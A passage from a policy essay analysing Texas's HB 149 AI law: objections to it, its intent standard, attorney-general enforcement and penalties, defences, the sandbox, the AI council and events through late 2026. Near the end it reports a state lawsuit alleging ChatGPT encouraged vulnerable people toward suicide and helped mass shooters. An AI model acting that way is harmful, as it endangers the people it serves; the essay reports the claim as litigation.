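Free-market groups objected to both versions of the bill, but their best-known statement concerned the draft that preceded HB 1709. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, 24 signatories, including Thierer and Czerniawski, warned that compliance costs would hurt small companies and favour the largest ones. They wanted Texas to help existing laws work for AI instead of adding new ones, and offered Utah's "light-touch AI framework" as a model. But HB 149 is lighter on disclosure than Utah's 2024 law, which required private businesses to disclose their use of generative AI in some circumstances, such as when a customer asked.

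Their objection to new laws still applies to HB 149, whose discrimination ban duplicates existing prohibitions. An innocent company may have to spend money to show its innocence. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, advise companies to document what their systems are for, follow a recognised risk management framework and be ready to answer the attorney general's questions. They expect many companies to be reviewed under the law but few to be punished.

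These costs are real but much smaller than those HB 1709 would have imposed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead* argued that companies using the most advanced language models would have had to rewrite HB 1709's compliance documents constantly, since developers modify those models almost monthly. That argument was somewhat exaggerated, because a modification counted only if it increased the risk of discrimination. But the yearly assessments alone would have been more work than anything HB 149 requires of most private companies.

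NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, accepted the limits on government and the narrow provisions on child sexual abuse material. It opposed the House bill partly because an unclear definition of "intent" could make developers liable for illegal material that users prompted their systems to produce. The enacted law largely addresses this concern because a defendant is not liable when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way, but courts must still decide what "intent" means.

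The objection about speech was strongest against the section on political viewpoint discrimination, which the Senate's version dropped. Czerniawski objected to the section on constitutional grounds and also argued that it expanded discrimination law by treating political opinion like a protected class. He thought lawmakers should restrain officials who pressure platforms to remove posts, not the platforms. Thierer told Pluribus News that he expected a court challenge if the bill became law, even without the section.

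The ban on encouraging crime is probably the easiest remaining target for such a challenge. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), Americans may advocate breaking the law unless they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. HB 149 doesn't require imminence, so a chatbot designed to promote peaceful but illegal protest might violate it. However, the law bars interpreting it to impose a requirement that harms free speech, so a court could read the ban narrowly.

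Dunmoyer had already answered part of the free-market case in 2024, when he and Whiting doubted that existing law covered AI as clearly as industry claimed. Even if it did, they argued, companies and consumers would face a confusing mixture of state and federal rules with different enforcers, and one state law under one enforcer would be clearer. They also pointed out that companies already met similar requirements under data privacy laws. Their argument for a single statute is good, but HB 149 only partly provides one. It gives enforcement to the attorney general, but its discrimination ban still depends on the scattered laws they found confusing.

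### Harm that nobody intended

Critics on the other side argue that an intent standard fails to address the way AI usually causes harm. A prejudiced manager can discriminate without software, but AI can repeat a hidden error across thousands of decisions while everyone involved believes the process is fair. Most of HB 149's prohibitions don't cover inadvertent harm, even though the Texas Legislature's own bill analysis cited such harm as a reason for the law. Witnesses had warned that unchecked systems "may inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make mistakes that hurt consumers.

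An intent standard also gives companies little reason to look for problems. HB 149 doesn't require a retailer to compare its pass rates, and a retailer that never does so has no evidence of discrimination in its files.

The best defence of the standard is that developers can't control everything their customers do. The National Law Review describes the standard as important protection for developers whose systems third parties might misuse. That is a good reason not to hold developers automatically responsible for every bad result, but it doesn't justify letting a company ignore a foreseeable fault in a tool it chose and uses every day. HB 1709's reasonable care standard would have distinguished between those cases, though it would have required more paperwork.

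Required testing can miss problems too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* criticises the guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms for not distinguishing between results across all jobs and results for each position. A company's overall figures can look fair while the tool excludes a group from particular jobs. Still, even a flawed test would give regulators and applicants something to examine, whereas HB 149 requires no test of private hiring tools.

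Dunmoyer's quoted remarks on HB 149 do not address the intent standard or this objection to it.

### Which of the 2024 recommendations survived

Texas followed Whiting and Dunmoyer most closely on enforcement. They had asked for a single enforcer in the attorney general's office, a chance to correct violations, a presumption of reasonable care for companies that follow recognised standards, and no private lawsuits. HB 149 includes all four, but its presumption doesn't depend on following a standard. The act also preempts local rules and distinguishes developers from deployers, as they recommended, and includes a regulatory sandbox, which they had asked lawmakers to consider.

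Their list of unacceptable uses survived only in part. The bans on social scoring and biometric identification now apply only to government, and the bans on manipulation and child sexual abuse material depend on intent. HB 149 does not specifically prohibit emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, biometric categorisation or predictive analytics, all of which they had called unacceptable in at least some forms.

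The duties on private companies mostly disappeared. HB 149 has no special safeguards for general-purpose AI, and no mandatory impact assessments, risk management programmes, audits or consumer appeals for high-risk systems. Whiting and Dunmoyer had also wanted to let Texans opt out of having their data used to train AI. HB 149 instead exempts AI training from the state's biometric privacy statute, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person.

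## Attorney general enforcement, the sandbox and the AI council

HB 149 leaves nearly all enforcement to the attorney general, an elected official. Because private companies have to report so little in advance, a case will usually start with a complaint from the public.

### From complaint to lawsuit

The attorney general must run an online portal where consumers can report violations, and has until 1 September 2026, eight months after the law took effect, to open it. A "consumer" is a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context, not in a commercial or employment one. The older job applicants in the hiring example might therefore be unable to use the portal, even though the discrimination ban covers age.

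Ferraro and Saber point out that a single complaint is enough for the attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The office can ask about a system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its inputs and outputs, its known limitations, and how the company measures its performance and monitors it after release. HB 1709 would have required developers of high-risk systems to document much of this for their customers, while HB 149 requires a company to supply it only if the attorney general asks.

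HB 149 lets the attorney general demand documents from a company only after someone files a complaint through the portal. The attorney general can still accuse a company based on other evidence, such as a news report.

If the attorney general decides that a company has broken the law, the office must send a written notice naming the provisions involved. The company then has 60 days to fix the violation, make any changes to its internal policies needed to prevent a repeat, and confirm both in a written statement with supporting documents. If it does all this in time, the attorney general cannot sue.

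The 60-day wait applies to every violation, however serious. If a company built a chatbot to encourage suicide, the attorney general would have to wait 60 days after notifying the company before asking a court to stop it under HB 149. To act sooner, the office would have to use a different law.

### What a violation costs

The final text allows fines higher than the $100,000 maximum The Texas Tribune reported during the session. A violation that the court considers curable carries a fine of $10,000 to $12,000, as does breaking a promise made in a cure statement. The fine is $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable violation and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. The state can also recover its legal costs and ask for an injunction. If the violator holds a state licence, the licensing agency can then suspend or revoke it and add a penalty of up to $100,000, but only on the attorney general's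 recommendation.

Suppose a chain of clinics uses AI to assess patients' symptoms without telling them. This violates the disclosure rule even if no one meant to hide it. A patient complains, and the attorney general sends the chain a notice on 1 March. If the chain starts informing patients, updates its policies and sends its statement by 29 April, it pays nothing.

If the chain ignores the notice, the attorney general can sue from 30 April. If the court finds one curable violation that continued for 30 days after the cure period, the basic penalty would be $10,000 to $12,000 and the daily penalties would add $60,000 to $1.2 million, for a total of $70,000 to $1,212,000. The court could instead count each uninformed patient as a separate violation. With 500 patients, the basic penalties alone would be $5 million to $6 million. HB 149 doesn't specify how to count violations, when the daily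 penalty starts or which violations are uncurable.

The example supports Dunmoyer's description of the law as seeking compliance rather than punishment, since the clinics have a strong reason to act once they receive a notice. They have much less reason to act before then, because a company that waits for a complaint can still fix the problem without paying a penalty. HB 149 does not limit how many times a company may do this for different violations.

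### Defences

HB 149 gives companies a defence when other people misuse their systems. It also protects a company that discovers a violation itself through testing, through feedback from others or by following state agencies' guidelines. The testing can include "red-team" testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

A company also has a defence if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework. The act names a guide to generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and also accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks.

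The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* calls these provisions a "safe harbor" for companies that discover potential violations through their own efforts. The act's wording is broader, because feedback can come from any person who believes a violation has occurred. An angry customer's email might count. The provisions also don't explicitly require a company to fix what it finds. A court would probably hesitate to protect a company that discovered a violation and let it continue, but the drafters should have ruled out that protection.

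HB 149 also presumes, unless the state proves otherwise, that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter". Nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. The earlier bill, HB 1709, did require it, so the presumption may be left over from that bill. It is hard to see what the presumption adds to a law mostly about intent.

### How much of the 2024 enforcement advice Texas took

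Whiting and Dunmoyer wrote in 2024 that the goal of accountability was compliance, but that Texas should carry "a big enough stick to dissuade bad actors". HB 149 includes most of their enforcement advice, some of it in a weaker form.

| 2024 advice | HB 149 |
|---|---|
| One enforcer, the attorney general | Adopted, with a secondary role for licensing agencies |
| Use the existing deceptive trade practices framework | Not adopted; the act has its own procedure and penalties |
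| A chance to cure violations | Adopted, with 60 days |
| A presumption of compliance for following recognised standards | Partly adopted; the presumption covers everyone, and standards matter only for the internal review defence |
| Audits, ideally by third parties | Not adopted |
| An independent system for complaints, linked to the audits | Partly adopted, as the attorney general's portal |
| Strong financial penalties | Adopted, up to $200,000 per violation |
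| No private right of action | Adopted |

The lack of audits matters most because an auditor can find a fault that no customer has noticed, whereas the portal works only if someone realises that an AI system has harmed them and reports it. Someone rejected by a hiring or lending tool may not know that the company used AI, because HB 149 doesn't require most businesses to disclose it.

Their version of the presumption would also have done more, because it would have rewarded companies for adopting a standard before anything went wrong.

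### A "new sheriff", but no private lawsuits

Dunmoyer told The Texas Tribune that HB 149 gave industry "protection against a litigious hellscape". He also pointed to the complaint portal and called the attorney general "a new sheriff in Texas' digital town". The two remarks make a coherent case, since people would have somewhere to take a complaint and companies would face one public enforcer instead of many private plaintiffs.

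He and Whiting had given the reasoning in 2024, when they warned that private suits would clog the courts and undo decades of Texas efforts to limit civil litigation. Weak claims are also a problem, because defending even a bad lawsuit is expensive and a start-up may settle one it would have won. Intent is especially costly to dispute because a company's lawyers would have to search its internal messages for evidence.

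Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin objected in the same article that such laws often amount to "nice words and sentiments" while people's rights go unprotected. He argued that the law would be effective only if citizens could sue. If the attorney general is busy, uninterested or friendly with the company, a person harmed by a violation has no way to enforce HB 149.

Texas's experience with its biometric privacy statute supports both men. It shows that a single enforcer can win sums that few private plaintiffs could, but can also leave a law unused for years. As with HB 149, only the attorney general can enforce the statute. The state filed its first case under it, against Meta, in 2022, more than a decade after passing it. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024. Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in May 2025 over location tracking, private browsing and biometric data, according to Law360's *Texas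 AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026).

HB 149 bars people from suing over a violation of the act or using one as the basis for a claim under another law. A family could still sue a chatbot's maker for negligence if they could prove it without relying on HB 149. The "protection" Dunmoyer describes is therefore mainly from a new kind of lawsuit that the act might otherwise have created.

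Welch's objection is the stronger argument when a violation seriously harms only a few people, because an office with limited staff will tend to choose large cases. Texas could have allowed individuals to sue only for their actual losses, or only after the attorney general declined to act. Either limit would have addressed part of his concern without encouraging mass litigation over technical breaches.

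### The regulatory sandbox

The sandbox lets a company test an AI system on real customers without a licence or registration that Texas law would normally require. The Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, runs it in consultation with the AI council.

For example, a start-up that wants to test an AI system for making small loans would need approval from DIR and from the agency that normally licenses lenders. Its application would have to describe the system and its intended use, assess the possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how the company would limit any harm, and prove that the company complied with any federal AI laws.

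The test could last up to 36 months, and DIR could extend it for good cause. HB 149 sets no maximum for an extension. Every quarter, the company would report on the system's performance, its efforts to reduce risks, and feedback from customers and others affected. DIR must keep trade secrets confidential. It must also report to the legislature each year on how many companies are taking part, how their systems have performed, and which laws might need to change.

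During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the start-up for breaking a rule the state has suspended. The act doesn't list which rules can be suspended, beyond licensing and similar requirements. The state may not suspend HB 149's own prohibitions and disclosure duties, so the start-up still could not intentionally discriminate. Federal lending law would also still apply, because a state cannot waive it.

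Ann Baddour, who directs the Fair Financial Services Project at Texas Appleseed, raised a problem with this arrangement at the Senate hearing in May 2025. According to the Dallas Express, she said it could be hard to see problematic practices "until after they've had negative impacts". She didn't necessarily oppose the bill, but suggested giving the AI council authority to examine participants.

The loan example shows why she might worry. If the software steered some borrowers into loans they couldn't repay, the defaults might not appear for a year, and the company would be writing its own quarterly reports in the meantime. The enacted law doesn't give the council power to examine anyone. The council or the licensing agency can recommend removing a company whose system poses an undue risk or breaks a law that still applies, but they need to learn of the problem first. Licensing agencies share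 oversight of the tests with DIR, which may help if they take an active role. Spot checks by those agencies would have been a modest addition.

Whiting and Dunmoyer gave sandboxes one sentence in 2024, which said that lawmakers should "consider" them. The sentence appeared in a passage on exemptions, which they described as less desirable but realistically part of the legislative process. They did not say how a sandbox should work.

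### The AI council and the cost of the law

The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council has seven seats, not the ten that The Texas Tribune reported during the session. The governor appoints three members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. The governor also chooses the chair from the seven members. Members must live in Texas and have knowledge of a relevant field, such as AI, privacy, ethics or public policy. They serve staggered four-year terms.

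The council is supposed to ensure that AI in Texas is ethical and doesn't harm public safety, identify laws that impede innovation, suggest how state agencies could use AI, and train state and local officials. It must also look for signs that technology companies have undue influence over regulation, and for AI tools that companies use to censor competitors or users.

The council's powers don't match that list. It can publish reports and make recommendations, but it cannot adopt binding rules or guidance or override a state agency, so it has no means of "ensuring" that any company's AI is ethical. HB 1709's council could have made rules.

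Texas Policy Research, which had urged lawmakers to reject the bill unless they made major changes, thought the council and the new enforcement work would expand the state at taxpayers' expense. It put the cost at more than $25 million over the first two years and more than $10 million a year after that, including about 20 new staff. It doubted that penalties would cover this cost. In another article, it criticised "unelected councils" and said the bill should have had an expiry date and an exemption for small businesses.

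The figures are about right. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) estimates that the final version would cost $24,937,448 through August 2027. Twelve of the new posts were for the attorney general's office, and Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* lists eight for DIR. Most of the new staff would therefore enforce the law rather than serve the council. The cost is also small relative to a two-year state budget of more than $300 billion.

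The objection to unelected councils is weaker when the council can only advise. But Texas Policy Research had a point about an expiry date, which would have made lawmakers decide later whether to keep the council.

HB 149 appropriates no money, so the estimate doesn't mean that agencies received any. A state agency may skip any duty under the act in a year when lawmakers haven't specifically funded it, but it must then tell the Legislative Budget Board and estimate what the duty would cost. The portal, the sandbox and DIR's support for the council could all lawfully stall for lack of funding.

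Dunmoyer's quoted remarks on HB 149 don't discuss this council. The advisory council he mentioned to the Daily Signal was the temporary one that HB 2060 created in 2023.

### What has happened since January 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a lawsuit or penalty under HB 149. Driscoll had found none by June. The act doesn't require the attorney general to publish notices, so the office may have sent some that companies resolved within 60 days without any public record.

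There is also no published count of complaints. An undated version of the attorney general's web page *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* directs complaints about AI systems to the office's privacy form. It is unclear whether that form is the portal HB 149 requires. The page also warns that complaints are open to the public, so a journalist or researcher could in principle ask to see them.

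DIR has published a standard notice that agencies can use to tell people they are dealing with AI. In the summer of 2026, its executive director, Tony Sauerhoff, told its board that appointments to the AI council were still pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. There is no record of appointments since then. Those six agencies are using a separate government sandbox created by Senate Bill 1964. There is no record of any company entering HB 149's sandbox for private businesses.

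StateScoop's *Texas governor names AI advisory board members* reports that Abbott named eight people to the Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board. That board guides the state's own use of AI and is separate from HB 149's council.

The attorney general, Ken Paxton, has been far more active under older laws. Before HB 149 took effect, his office was investigating whether AI platforms misled children into thinking they were receiving real therapy, according to the law firm Hudson Cook's *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers for Allegedly Misleading Children*. Law360 reports that Texas brought deceptive trade practices claims against five television makers, the health software company Epic Systems and the gaming platform Roblox in roughly the three months to February 2026.

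On 23 October 2026, Paxton brought his largest AI case, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His office alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and had helped mass shooters (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). HB 149 bans AI that encourages self-harm or violence, but the state sued under its deceptive trade practices laws and asked for up to $10,000 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

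The choice makes sense because, under HB 149, Paxton would have had to give OpenAI 60 days to fix the problem before suing, and then prove that the company intended ChatGPT to encourage these acts. A deception case can instead focus on whether OpenAI misled people about the product's safety. Deception law is also the framework that Whiting and Dunmoyer recommended for AI in 2024.

The lawsuit weakens Dunmoyer's claim that HB 149 gives companies clear rules. Paxton asked the court to make OpenAI block minors from ChatGPT and get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models, neither of which HB 149 requires. A company can follow every rule in the act and still face demands for much stricter controls under a general law against deception.

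The case also illustrates the risk of relying on one elected enforcer. If Paxton ignored a violation of HB 149 by a political ally, nobody else could sue over it. He was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff notes that Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexual deepfakes made with his chatbot, Grok, while California had opened an investigation. None of this shows that the suit against OpenAI lacks merit or that politics explains the difference.

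Texas will soon have a new attorney general enforcing the act. In November 2026, voters elected a new attorney general and a new governor who have both promised more regulation of industry and more consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. If Abbott doesn't fill the three AI council seats he appoints, his successor will fill them and choose the chair.
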